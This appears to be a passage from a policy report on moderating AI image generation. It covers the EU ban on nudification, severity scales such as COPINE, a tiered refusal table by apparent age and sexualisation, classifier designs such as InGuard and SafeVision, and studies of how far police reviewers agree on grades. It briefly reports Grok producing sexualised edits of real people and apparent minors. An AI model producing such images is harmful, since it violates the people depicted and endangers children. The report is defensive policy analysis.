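The European Union responded in July 2026 by amending its AI Act to ban nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. The ban took effect on 2 December. According to the wording reproduced in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A companion clause prohibits systems that generate CSAM.

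The European ban applies to a provider if its system was designed to make such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of a system that lacks adequate safeguards against them. The second condition could cover a general-purpose model like Grok. The new British offence on AI models is narrower, because it concerns models optimised to make CSAM. The European fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

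Providers will find it difficult to establish consent. The law requires consent to the particular edit, but a model receives only a photograph and an instruction from someone who may not be the person shown. A cautious provider will probably refuse all sexualised edits of real people.

It is also unclear whether a bikini edit shows "intimate parts". The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). For children, the ban uses the definition in a 2011 directive, which focuses on sexual conduct and sexual organs, so an image of a child edited into a swimsuit would usually fall outside that definition.

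The EU's ban on AI nudification has had little visible effect, though it is only a few days old. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites.

### Grading an edit

Musk's policy of prohibiting only illegal images gave X no clear rule for the most common edits. A provider that waited for the European ban would have waited eleven months, and the ban might still have allowed bikini edits. A rule against showing real people in less clothing than they wore in the uploaded photograph would have stopped most of these edits in December 2025, without anyone having to work out which country's law applied.

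The severity scales would not have produced that rule either. If a user uploads a photograph of a girl in school uniform and edits it to show her in a swimsuit, in an ordinary pose, the result fits COPINE level 1, as a family beach photograph would. The same edit to a photograph of her mother has no grade, because the scale covers only children. Both edits are objectionable because of the difference between the uploaded photograph and the result, which a classifier that sees only the result cannot detect.

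One exception in the European law makes this kind of comparison. For images of adults, an edit does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. A provider could extend the comparison to clothing and pose, and refuse any edit of a real person that adds exposure or makes the pose sexual. Musk could then edit himself into a bikini only if the provider could confirm that he was the man in the photograph. The provider would still have to decide whether a swimsuit edit of a child is more or less serious than a nude edit of an adult, and no existing scale ranks one against the other.

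## Turning a severity scale into a tiered refusal policy

Police investigators grade pictures that people have already made and collected, whereas an image model must decide whether to provide a single picture, either before generating it or just after. Some of what investigators have learned about grading is useful here too, but a provider that copied one of their scales into its output policy would refuse the wrong images.

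### From a seized collection to a single request

The parts of a severity scale that describe what a picture shows transfer best to a refusal policy. A sexualised pose, a focus on the genital area and sexual activity look the same in a generated image as in a photograph, and these features define most of COPINE levels 5 and above. The order of those levels matters less to a provider than to a judge choosing a sentence, because an image model should refuse all of them. The order can only affect what the provider does after the refusal.

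The lower COPINE levels depend partly on facts about the photographer and the collector, which have no equivalent in a request for one new image. An unsure investigator can also compare the picture with others in the same series, ask a colleague, or wait until police identify the child, but a classifier usually has to answer within seconds.

Investigators also have some reason to suspect the owner of a computer they seize, so several hundred pictures of children in swimwear on it deserve a closer look. Most people who ask an image model for a picture of children on a beach presumably want just that. A grade that works as a warning sign on a suspect's computer would produce mostly false alarms among ordinary users, for the same reason that a classifier's precision falls when forbidden requests are rare.

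The provider has better evidence of intent than an investigator, who must infer from the files what their owner wanted, because the user of an image model states it in words. The session also shows what the user asked for earlier, and if he uploads a photograph, the provider can compare it with the result. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and pictures, starts from the observation that a harmless photograph and a harmless instruction can together produce a harmful picture. A provider therefore has to judge the photograph, the instruction and the session as one request.

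### Why one ladder is not enough

A provider that refused everything on the COPINE scale would refuse level 1, which includes ordinary pictures of children in swimwear or at play. Starting refusals at level 5 would allow those pictures, but it would also allow levels 2 to 4, which include images of naked children and children posed in ways that suggest sexual interest. A provider should refuse those as well. The scale also doesn't cover adults, so an output policy needs separate rules for them.

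AI companies have written scales that include adults, but some of these don't take age into account. Microsoft, which supplies filters to developers who build on AI models, sorts sexual images into four levels: safe, low, medium and high. Non-sexual nudity is "safe", fashion modelling is "low", and hard-core pornography and the sexual exploitation of children are both "high". *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a safety system from the Chinese company Alibaba, grades the sexual content of prompts from 0 to 5. Regular swimwear is at level 2, lingerie is at level 3, and sexual acts, full nudity and CSAM are all at level 5.

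Neither scale has a separate level for a suggestive picture of an apparent minor that falls short of CSAM. If a provider grades pictures only on pose and clothing, a sexualised picture of a teenager gets the same grade as an underwear advertisement with an adult model, and the provider has to refuse both or allow both wherever it sets the cut-off.

A provider could make one cut-off work by ranking every sexualised image of a minor above every image of an adult, but the score would no longer measure a single quality. If the apparent age of a sexualised figure fell from 18 to 17, the image would jump past every grade of adult pornography. A moderator who saw only the score would not know whether to check the figure's age or pose.

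Developers can also mistake a classifier's confidence score for a severity grade. According to *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, which covers an older image model, Google blocks output when a confidence score passes a set level. That score estimates how likely an image is to belong in a category, not how severe the image is. A classifier might label one picture "mildly suggestive" with 99% confidence and a dark, blurred one "sexual act" with only 60%. A provider that treated those scores as severity grades would respond more harshly to the milder picture.

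Microsoft's filter settings use severity, but they are easy to misread. The documentation describes the setting that flags only the most severe content as the "most restrictive", although it blocks the least. A developer who wants strict filtering could therefore choose the weakest setting.

### Age against sexualisation

A policy is simpler if it rates how old the person looks separately from how far the picture sexualises them. A picture is explicit if it shows sexual activity or has a sexual focus on the genital or anal area. A suggestive picture does neither, but presents the person sexually through pose, framing or clothing. For children, "suggestive" corresponds roughly to COPINE level 5 and "explicit" to levels 6 to 10. Levels 1 to 4 have no category of their own, so a moderator classifies those pictures by what they show.

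The table turns the two judgments into tiers of an output policy, each of which sets a fixed response to a kind of request or image. The last column adds a flag for real people who could be identified, typically because the user has uploaded their photograph or named them.

| Apparent age | Not sexualised | Suggestive | Explicit | Extra rule if the person is real and identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
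| Clearly adult | Allow | Provider's choice | Provider's choice | Without confirmed consent, refuse sexualised images and edits that add exposure |
| Uncertain | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse edits that add exposure |
| Clearly minor | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse edits that add exposure |

A provider using this table refuses every sexualised picture of an apparent minor, including those that are lawful where the user lives. For invented children, refusing is partly a precaution. Under this rule, the provider does not have to work out whether a court in Ottawa or London would convict. The provider must still refuse anything else that local law forbids.

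Uncertain age matters only when the picture is sexualised. A provider can allow a picture of a student in a library without deciding whether she is 16 or 20, but if the same figure appears in a suggestive pose, the provider treats her as a minor. If the prompt calls her a child, that should be enough to treat her as one, however old she looks. Calling her an adult should not be enough if she looks 15, because other people who see the picture will judge her age by her appearance.

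OpenAI has used a milder version of this rule. In a letter published by US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office, OpenAI described a classifier for its video generator, Sora, that predicted whether a text or image depicted someone under 18. If it did, the company applied "much stricter thresholds" to sexual, violent and self-harm content. For Sora 2, it extended stricter moderation to images of "young-looking persons", according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, as OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* notes, but these safeguards show that a large provider was willing to let apparent age change the limit on sexual content. A stricter threshold is still weaker than a refusal, since some suggestive images could fall below it.

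Nudity needs an extra rule for children. A nude adult in a life-drawing class is not sexualised, and the first column covers that picture. But under the English test of indecency, a photorealistic image of a nude child could be criminal even if nobody meant it sexually, and few people need such an image. A cautious provider will refuse photorealistic nudity of apparent minors except for controlled medical uses, and keep "allow" for everything else in that cell.

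### What the provider does next

Refusing an image and penalising a user are separate decisions. The refusal depends on the image's grade, but any penalty should also depend on what the user did, much as the Court of Appeal in *Oliver* considered both the level of the images and the offender's conduct.

If a user asks for a picture of a birthday party at a swimming pool and the model, unprompted, draws one of the children in a suggestive pose, the provider should discard the picture and make another. The user has done nothing wrong and needs no warning. If a different user asks for the suggestive pose, the provider should refuse outright, even though the resulting picture might be identical. It should also keep a record, because a second or third such request would justify a closer look.

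*InGuard* shows how a provider can build a safe alternative into the model. The system grades each prompt using the numbers into which the model has converted it. It blocks prompts at sexual level 5 before the model starts generating the image. At levels 3 and 4, it alters the numbers so that the model should produce a safe picture that keeps as much of the request as possible, for example by adding clothes. Another check stops the process if the half-finished image still appears unsafe.

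Rewriting suits requests for images of adults that go slightly further than a provider allows. It would be a poor response to someone who deliberately asks for a sexualised image of a child, because he would still receive a picture of a child made at his request and would not be told that he had broken a rule. The *InGuard* scale does not include apparent age, so a provider that adopted the design would need to check age first and exclude requests for sexualised children from rewriting.

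A safe alternative can also score worse than a refusal in a test. Lee and colleagues score a refusal 0, a harmless picture 1, and harmful pictures 2 or 3. That is reasonable for their purpose, because all their test requests are meant to produce harmful results. But a provider that tried only to lower its average score would learn to refuse whenever it could have offered a harmless picture instead.

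Human review should come before any serious penalty. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that the company's experts look at content only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. This limits how many private pictures staff see, and it means a person checks the classifier's age estimate before a user loses their account. An estimated 40% chance that a figure is under 18 is enough to refuse a suggestive picture, but not nearly enough to accuse the user of a crime. The exact cut-off for each response depends on how much harm would come from acting wrongly and from failing to act.

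On the enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google promises to notify users of confirmed violations, consider restrictions for repeat violations, and hear appeals. OpenAI says it immediately bans accounts involved in uploading or requesting CSAM. When the user is on another company's app, OpenAI tells the developer and lets it ban them, then cuts off the developer if the pattern continues. Gradual penalties make sense for adult content that breaks a house rule, but a confirmed request for explicit images of a child warrants a ban the first time.

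The last step is a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of suspected CSAM in the United States. OpenAI also reports attempts to make or upload "child sexual exploitation material", a wider term that its 2025 statement does not define. If the term covered every suggestive picture of an apparent minor, investigators would receive many reports about lawful images of people who do not exist.

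Reports would be more useful if they were reserved for material that appears to meet a legal definition and for signs that a real child is in danger. Even a mild uploaded photograph can be such a sign, because it may be a still from a video of much worse abuse. A suggestive edit of a neighbour's child might also justify a report when a picture of an invented child in the same pose would not.

### Four harmless requests

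A family beach scene contains children who are clearly minors and are not sexualised, so the provider allows it. If a mother uploads her own beach photograph and asks for a bluer sky, the flag for real people applies, but the provider still allows the edit because it adds no exposure. Some developers might still block it. Google's *Vertex AI V1 API* lets them choose whether a model may generate people of all ages, adults only, or nobody. The adults-only setting suits a dating app, but it would block the beach picture because it contains children, whatever they are doing.

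A paediatric diagram is the hardest of the four cases. It may show only a child's genital area, so a classifier that checked only for that focus would call it explicit. The classifier must therefore also apply the definition's requirement that the image be sexual. A labelled line drawing in a neutral position for an anatomy lesson is not sexualised, and the provider should allow it. A photorealistic version carries more risk, and fewer people need it.

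A hospital that does need one could apply for special access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) offers partners case-by-case exceptions to some of the company's rules, though its examples do not mention medical images. With such an arrangement, the provider would know who was asking and why, instead of trusting a sentence in the prompt.

An adult swimwear catalogue falls in the top row, in the first or second column depending on the poses. Microsoft's description of "low" severity includes fashion modelling, so a developer who blocked everything rated "low" or higher might block the catalogue. On the *InGuard* scale, regular swimwear is below the level at which the system intervenes.

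A generated model may still look 17. The provider can release the picture if the pose is neutral, but if it is suggestive, the best response is to generate the scene again with somebody who is plainly older. This is little inconvenience to an honest retailer.

In the last case, a user uploads a photograph of a woman in a coat, apparently a stranger, and asks to see her in a swimsuit. The result could be identical to a page of the catalogue, but the edit exposes more of her body, so the provider refuses unless it can confirm her consent. A request for a different coat could go ahead because it would not expose more of her.

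Asking users to confirm that they have permission is a weak substitute for consent. Digital Watch reports that people uploading pictures to Sora 2 had to attest that the people shown had consented, which may deter a careless user but not a dishonest one. A provider could instead let people verify their own faces once and then try on any clothes they like.

The wording of such a rule needs care. In January 2026 xAI announced a block on "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing" (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). The company presumably meant edits that put people into revealing clothes, but read literally, the rule could also stop a woman from changing the background of her own holiday picture because she is wearing a bikini in it.

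### What providers publish

Much of what large AI companies publish about sexual images sets rules for users, and less of it explains how the model decides. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), for instance, lists what people may not do. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* come closer to an output policy because they describe what the app should not generate. The table compares the rules of four companies. xAI now publishes its rules under another name, in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

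| Provider | Sexualised images of minors | Sexual images of adults | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans sexualising anyone under 18 | Lists no general ban | Bans non-consensual intimate content, and use of a likeness without consent if it could confuse people about authenticity |
| Google | The Gemini app should not exploit or sexualise children | Bans explicit content, with possible exceptions | Bans non-consensual intimate imagery |
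| SpaceXSI | Bans sexualising or exploiting children | Lists no general ban | Bans undressing real people or altering their image into an intimate or sexual context |
| Microsoft | Puts child sexual exploitation at the top severity level | Developers choose the cut-off | Has no separate grade for edits without consent |

OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all ban the sexualisation of children, not only illegal images. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, lists sexualisation separately from CSAM. This agrees with the age-by-sexualisation table. But none of the three companies defines sexualisation in these documents, so a moderator could not tell from them whether an image of a fully clothed teenager in a dance pose is acceptable. The documents also give no general rule for uncertain age.

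They disagree about adults, so the age-by-sexualisation table leaves the adult cells to the provider. A provider that allows adult content may also want to consider the user's age, separately from the age of the person in the picture. OpenAI (2025) described extra limits on potentially age-inappropriate content in 4o image generation for users it believed to be under 18.

Exceptions are a weak point in Google's rules. The company says it may make exceptions to its prohibited-use policy for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, and the wording does not rule out exceptions to the ban on child exploitation. If the policy defines sexualisation properly, medical diagrams need no exception. No exception should cover a sexualised picture of an apparent minor, even for art, because anybody can claim an artistic purpose and a model has no reliable way to check it.

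Google's filters come closer to judging age and sexual content separately than its written policy suggests. In the documentation for its current image models, Google lists separate filter categories for children, sexual content and celebrities, and applies each to both prompts and finished images. A developer can tell from an error code whether age or sexual content caused a block. Google does not explain there how it combines the categories when an image is borderline on both age and sexual content.

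The Grok episode led xAI to broaden its rules. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), dated January of that year, banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" but had no clause on undressing people. A bikini edit is not obviously pornographic, but the August 2026 clause on intimate or sexual contexts is much more likely to cover it. That clause is also not limited to places where such images are illegal, unlike the block X announced in January 2026, reported in SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

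OpenAI's rules are less clear about the same edit. To refuse it, the company would have to treat a swimsuit as "intimate content" or find that the picture could confuse people about whether it was authentic. A user who labelled the picture as fake could dispute the second ground, although the woman might be just as upset.

A published rule is weak evidence of what a model will refuse. xAI banned the sexualisation of children in its January 2025 policy, almost a year before Grok produced sexualised images of apparent minors on X.

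### A separate class for suggestive images

A classifier can apply the age-by-sexualisation table automatically only if it recognises suggestive images as a separate group. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built such a classifier in *SAFEVISION*. Their larger dataset puts suggestive poses and explicit acts into a single "Sexual" category. But for a smaller, harder test set of 2,863 images, they defined a "Sexy" class for highly suggestive pictures without exposed genitals or explicit acts. This class falls between "Normal", which includes nude figures in art, and several explicit classes.

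This division lets a provider allow suggestive pictures of adults and still refuse explicit ones. The suggestive class is broad enough to include people kissing without any exposure, so refusing the whole class would block many wedding pictures.

Age appears only in a class for sexual images of infants and toddlers. There is no separate class for a 14-year-old, so a provider would need to add at least one for suggestive images of apparent minors. This is easier with SafeVision than with most classifiers, because its categories are defined in written instructions and new ones can be added without retraining. A provider could write the cells of the table into those instructions and edit them when its policy changed. It would then have to test whether the classifier judged a teenager's age and pose accurately, since a written definition does not guarantee that.

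### The case for a binary rule

A provider could avoid most of this work by refusing every sexual image of anyone. The rule is easy for users to remember and treats everybody alike. Moderators would not have to decide whether a sexualised figure is 17 or 19, which even doctors do badly. Staff would look at fewer doubtful pictures, and nobody could complain that a similar image had received a different grade. A company that makes slides or children's books would lose little.

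Under a binary rule, someone must still decide whether images such as those in a swimwear catalogue count as "sexual". A line strict enough to catch a suggestive pose by a teenager will probably also block much adult fashion. Relaxing it to allow those fashion images lets through pictures of teenagers that would be refused under the age-by-sexualisation table. A binary rule also gives the same response to a student who phrases an anatomy request clumsily and a user who keeps asking for explicit images of children. A provider that decides to report only the second user is already grading requests by severity.

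*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post about OpenAI's launch of image generation, makes the broader objection that when a company designs its rules around the worst case, nobody notices the loss of useful things people would have made, because they never appear. The objection is fair for catalogues, medical teaching and art, but much weaker against refusing sexualised pictures of apparent minors, which have few legitimate uses.

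Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that graded responses spare harmless requests. Across five image models, *InGuard* blocked or noticeably altered between 2.6% and 4.5% of harmless requests. For a conventional system that could only block, the figure was between 9.3% and 10.6%, and the proportion of requests ending safely was about the same as with *InGuard* or slightly lower.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tiers because the two systems used different classifiers, and the conventional system blocked sexual prompts from level 3 while *InGuard* blocked them only at level 5. The figures also combine sexual content with gore and protected cartoon characters. The final scoring counted suggestive images without explicit exposure as safe, so the results do not measure how well either system would enforce a rule against suggestive pictures of minors.

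A tiered policy can still be fairly simple. For apparent minors, any sexualisation leads to a refusal, and the grades affect only what happens afterwards. A small provider without trained reviewers could extend the same rule to adults, refuse edits that expose real people, and still allow beach scenes and anatomy drawings. It would offer a narrower range of images, and it would still need somebody qualified to handle suspected CSAM.

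## How far trained people agree when they grade images

A tiered output policy is fair only if different people put the same image in the same tier. If they don't, users who ask for similar pictures will get different answers, and the provider will have no dependable labels for training or checking a classifier. The closest evidence comes from two British studies and one Dutch study in which police staff separately graded the same seized images. Agreement ranged from poor to almost perfect, and much of the difference comes from the images the researchers used.

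### What kappa measures

Raw agreement is the share of images on which two people gave the same answer. It overstates their reliability when one answer is much more common than the other. If two reviewers each picked 5% of a set of images at random and marked them illegal, they would still agree on about 90% of the set, because both would answer "lawful" nearly every time.

Kappa corrects for this:

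kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each kept their own mix of answers but assigned them to images at random. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance.

In the Dutch study, two police reviewers agreed on 89.4% of files, with a kappa of 0.670. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), which concerns the reliability of forensic examiners, rearranges the kappa formula so that observed agreement equals (1 − kappa) × chance agreement + kappa. With the Dutch figures, 0.894 = 0.33 × chance agreement + 0.67, so chance agreement was about 68%. Two reviewers would agree that often by chance if each put four-fifths of the files in one category and the rest in another. The Dutch reviewers' agreement was about 21 percentage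 points above chance, or two-thirds of the possible 32.

The same re-analysis describes a simplified case in which reviewers recognise the right answer for some images and make shrewd guesses about the others. Kappa is then the share they recognise. Real reviewers don't divide their work so neatly, but in this simplified case a kappa of 0.67 means that they guessed at a third of the files, which is not apparent from the 89.4% figure.

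Researchers often attach words to kappa values. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) gives the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". On a stricter scale by McHugh, 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak". These words are conventions, and neither scale accounts for how serious a wrong grade would be.

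### Five coders and one man's collection

In their 2017 study, Kloess and colleagues had five coders decide whether each file was an indecent image of a child, yes or no. The coders were four police employees and a researcher who had worked for more than eight years in a national police unit on child sexual abuse. None of the police employees graded such images in their current jobs, although one had done so in the past. The software showed the files to each coder in a different order, so the number of images that any two coders had both coded varied from 1,212 to 2,233.

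Raw agreement between pairs of coders was 87% to 95%, but kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. Kloess and colleagues set the lowest acceptable kappa at 0.61 and reported that four of the ten pairs reached it, though their table shows three, with a fourth at 0.60.

Of the images that at least one of two coders called indecent, both coders called between 30% and 60% indecent, depending on the pair. For the pair with the lowest kappa, the published percentages imply that out of 1,815 images, both coders marked about 105 as indecent, only one marked about 235, and neither marked the remaining 1,475 or so. They agreed on 87% of the images, but nearly all of that agreement was on images that neither marked as indecent. Even the best pair disagreed on roughly 65 images, compared with about 95 that both marked as indecent.

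Kappa may understate agreement when one answer is rare. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* reports an adjusted version for this reason. For a yes-or-no question, the adjusted figure is twice the observed agreement minus one, which would raise the worst pair from 0.39 to 0.74. But the adjustment treats the two answers as equally common. The rare answer matters most to somebody who has to refuse or remove indecent images, and the coders disagreed on it more often than they agreed.

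The four lowest kappas all involve the same coder. Without her, the range would be 0.56 to 0.73, so one person with a different threshold can change the result considerably in a group of five.

Of the images that all five had coded, 112 were called indecent by at least one coder. All five agreed on only 39 of these. The researchers took 20 of the agreed images and 36 of the disputed ones to a focus group. They classed 17 of the 20 agreed images as showing prepubescent children, but only 9 of the 36 disputed ones. Category C, the lowest of the three English sentencing categories, accounted for 22 of the disputed images and 8 of the agreed ones.

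### Five analysts and 99 illegal images

The coders lacked recent practice, which was an obvious weakness. For *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) therefore recruited five forensic analysts from a British police force who graded such images every day. The head of their unit chose 100 files from closed cases that had ended in convictions, aiming for a spread of ages and severity. One file had missing data, which left 99.

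The analysts worked separately. For each image, they recorded whether it showed a child, estimated the child's age and assigned category A, B or C. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.91 for the categories. It was lowest for category B, at 0.86, and most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Some arose because the analysts found the guideline's wording unclear about where A ends and B begins. In one case, four analysts chose A and the fifth chose C, which the researchers attributed to a mistake.

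Agreement on age was much lower. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the equivalent of kappa for numbers, was 0.63, where 1 means identical estimates. Some analysts consistently gave higher ages than others, and their average estimates for the same set of images ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 years. Ignoring those consistent differences raised the correlation to 0.73. For a typical image, the highest and lowest estimates were four or five years apart.

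The analysts could disagree about age and still agree about the category because the category didn't depend on exact age. If one analyst thought a child was 4 and another thought 8, both would still classify the person as a child. Analysts do not normally estimate ages at work, and they told the researchers they consider only whether somebody is under or over 18. No analyst estimated that anybody in the set was older than 16, so the low correlation is weak evidence about the hardest decision, which concerns people close to 18.

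### Votes hidden and votes visible

*Gold Standard or Gold-Plated* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) tested whether reviewers influence one another. The study, done with the Dutch National Police, used 2,031 images and videos that one police expert had already classified. In May 2025, two more experts who did this work daily sorted the files into CSAM, animal pornography and "Other". They could not see earlier votes for the first 1,000 files but could for the remaining 1,031.

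When the votes were visible, raw agreement rose from 89.4% to 97.1% and kappa from 0.670 to 0.893. Most disagreements in both rounds were about whether a file was CSAM or "Other", and so about whether it crossed the threshold of illegality.

The comparison is flawed because the reviewers saw different files in the two rounds and always did the round with hidden votes first. The second set may have been easier, or they may have learned from the first. Still, there is some reason to think that seeing the votes mattered, because kappa rose from 0.601 to 0.893 for images but only from 0.812 to 0.829 for videos. A video contains more evidence than a still, so reviewers have less need of a colleague's opinion. One reviewer admitted to checking the other votes in some doubtful cases. Another remark suggests that a reviewer was more likely to follow a colleague they knew and trusted.

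Rottier and colleagues warn that visible votes may produce a "follow the leader" effect. If so, a kappa of 0.893 partly reflects moderators copying each other rather than judging independently. A provider that wants to know whether its policy is clear should therefore measure agreement before its moderators see each other's answers. The hidden-vote figure for images is the lowest of the Dutch results and the most relevant to an image model.

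Organisations differ on whether they hide reviewers' votes as a safeguard. Of the five the researchers examined that had hash databases or hash-sharing arrangements, one hid votes, two let reviewers see them, one did both and one had no fixed procedure. Adding a third reviewer is another safeguard. In the round with visible votes, at least one of the three experts disagreed on about 8% of files. Rottier and colleagues discuss this figure as if it were a false-positive rate, but a disagreement doesn't show which reviewer was wrong.

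They recommend three independent reviews for criminal investigations, where a mistake could help convict somebody. For removing material from websites, they think two are usually enough, with a third when a reviewer is unsure. Two reviews would also suit a provider building a set of labelled images, especially if it added a third reviewer whenever the first two disagreed. At the Dutch disagreement rate for hidden votes, about 106 files in every 1,000 would need that third review. Limiting third reviews would also reduce staff's exposure to distressing material, which was one reason an organisation in the study had stopped doing them routinely.

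### Why the results seem to conflict

The table shows the results side by side. The chance figures and the 94% for the forensic analysts are calculated from the published results.

| Study | Graders | Decision | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kloess and colleagues, 2017 | Five coders | Indecent image of a child, or not | 87–95% | 79–89% | 0.39–0.73 |
| Kloess and colleagues, 2021 | Five forensic analysts | Category A, B or C | About 94% | About 34% | 0.91 |
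| Rottier and colleagues, votes hidden | Two police experts | CSAM, animal pornography or "Other" | 89.4% | About 68% | 0.670 |
| Rottier and colleagues, votes visible | The same two experts | The same | 97.1% | About 73% | 0.893 |

The forensic analysts' raw agreement was no higher than that of the best pairs of coders. The analysts' kappa was much higher because their images fell into three categories of similar size, so they would have agreed by chance only a third of the time. Most of the coders' files were plainly not illegal, so the coders would have agreed by chance more than 79% of the time.

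The two British studies also tested different decisions. Both drew on cases that had ended in convictions, but the coders saw whatever was on the offender's devices, including many lawful pictures. The analysts saw files chosen to illustrate degrees of severity, and every analyst put all 99 in an illegal category, so they never disagreed about whether an image was lawful. Kloess and colleagues acknowledge that such a set is likely to contain mostly illegal images, and want future studies to include lawful pornography and "indicative" images, the British police label for borderline pictures. The kappa of 0.91 is good evidence that trained people can rank illegal images by severity, but almost no evidence that they can tell the least severe of them from lawful ones.

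Experience probably helps, and the analysts did this work daily while most of the coders did not, but the Dutch result suggests that experience is a weaker explanation for the gap. The Dutch reviewers were also full-time experts, yet when they had to separate CSAM from everything else without seeing earlier votes, their kappa for images was 0.601, well within the range of the British coders.

Wells, Finkelhor and colleagues (2007), in *Defining Child Pornography*, studied 34 American investigations from 2000 and 2001 in which police looked into possession of CSAM and arrested nobody. In one, a rental company had repossessed a man's computer and found images of naked children, about 100 by the investigators' count. Investigators struggled with the same two questions that divided the British coders, whether images were explicit enough to meet the legal definition and how old the people in them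 were. They more readily treated an image as illegal when the child had not reached puberty. The cases are old, and American law has changed since.

### Knowledge that is not in the picture

Rottier and colleagues spent two hours going through 49 disputed files with the two Dutch reviewers. The reviewers referred 22 times to whether a file belonged to a known series, 20 times to age, 17 times to pose, framing and intent, and 7 times to captions or other text. These counts do not measure how often each problem occurs, because they come from a discussion with only two people about files that the researchers had partly picked by hand.

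Series came up most often, even though the police had tried to limit such material when choosing the files. Dutch case law allows a whole series of pictures to count as CSAM if at least one of them shows explicit abuse. Two reviewers could therefore label the same neutral-looking picture differently without either misreading it, because one recognised a setting or logo from the series and marked it as CSAM, while the other had never seen the series and marked it "Other".

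British analysts told Kloess and colleagues that they work under the opposite rule and must grade each image on its own, even if they recognise the set it came from. A neutral picture from a known series would count as indicative. The same file could be classed as CSAM in a Dutch database and fall outside all three illegal categories in a British one, even if analysts in both countries agree on what it shows.

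This cause of disagreement applies to uploaded photographs but not to people the model invents. Moderators reviewing a user's session could disagree for a similar reason, because one who has read the earlier requests may judge the last picture differently from one who has seen only that picture. The provider can prevent this by giving every reviewer the same information, which is easier than training them to see a pose the same way.

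The Dutch reviewers were also unsure whether text embedded in an image could make a neutral picture CSAM. Image models can produce pictures with writing in them, so an output policy should state whether reviewers should judge the words and the picture together. The British coders sometimes relied on file names to decide that an image was indecent, and the prompt plays much the same role for a generated image.

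### Age, and what people do when they are unsure

Both British groups found adolescents hardest to judge. The analysts described people who looked between 16 and 20 as borderline, and they struggled when a person's face and body seemed to be different ages. The same problems arise with generated people. They also have no true age, so the provider has to define what counts as the right answer, for example as the majority view of several people who judged the figure independently.

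Researchers can test how well reviewers judge age by using photographs of people whose ages are known. In the 2009 experiment by Cattaneo and others, doctors did no better than lay people. The pictures came from authorised pornographic websites whose performers were all adults, so every mistake was an adult taken for a minor. The results suggest a risk of overblocking, but they do not show how often the same doctors would have taken a 16-year-old for an adult.

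Some disagreements about age arise because people handle the same doubt differently. A Dutch reviewer who suspected that somebody was under 18 but could not be certain chose "Other". The British analysts similarly pick the less serious category when they are unsure, because a jury might be unsure too. One coder in the 2017 study leaned towards including borderline images because she felt that leaving them out would do the children a disservice.

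A written rule for doubtful cases would remove this kind of disagreement, but a provider's rule should probably differ from that of the police. Under the age-by-sexualisation table, the model refuses to produce a sexualised figure of uncertain age. Police procedure classes many of the same images as lawful because the police may have to prove their case. A provider that tested its model against police grades would count some correct refusals as mistakes, since analysts can grade an image "not CSAM" when they are unsure.

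Under the rule, moderators would still disagree about age in some cases. They would have to separate people who are clearly adults from people of uncertain age, instead of adults from minors, and some figures will fall close to that line too.

The analysts also said they were less confident about boys and about children who were not white. One suggested that they might lack practice, because most of the images they saw showed white girls. A Dutch reviewer likewise found age harder to estimate in a person of Asian appearance. These are impressions, and none of the studies measured accuracy by ethnic group. If they are right, reviewers could agree well on one group of generated people and badly on another, and an overall kappa would not show the difference. A provider whose users ask for pictures of people worldwide should calculate agreement separately for each group and recruit reviewers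 with varied backgrounds.

### Pose and framing

Disagreements about pose apply most directly to generated images, because they concern what the picture shows. The Dutch reviewers disagreed about pictures of partly clothed children when one thought the camera drew attention to the body and the other could imagine an innocent explanation, such as a parent photographing a child at play. British analysts had the same difficulty with naturist pictures, which they treated as lawful unless the image had a sexual focus. One analyst pointed out that "erotic posing" is a subjective description.

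Reviewers grading a photograph are partly guessing at the photographer's purpose, which might be to record a playful family moment. A generated picture records no such moment, so reviewers can judge only the picture itself unless the user's request makes a purpose clear.

A provider could therefore ask reviewers to answer narrow questions about a picture, such as whether the framing centres on the genital area, before they decide whether it is sexualised. This would show where two reviewers disagreed. It might also improve their agreement, but none of the three studies tried it. Even experienced analysts disagreed over categories A and B because the guideline's wording was unclear, so a provider should not expect reviewers to agree more often when given only the word "suggestive".

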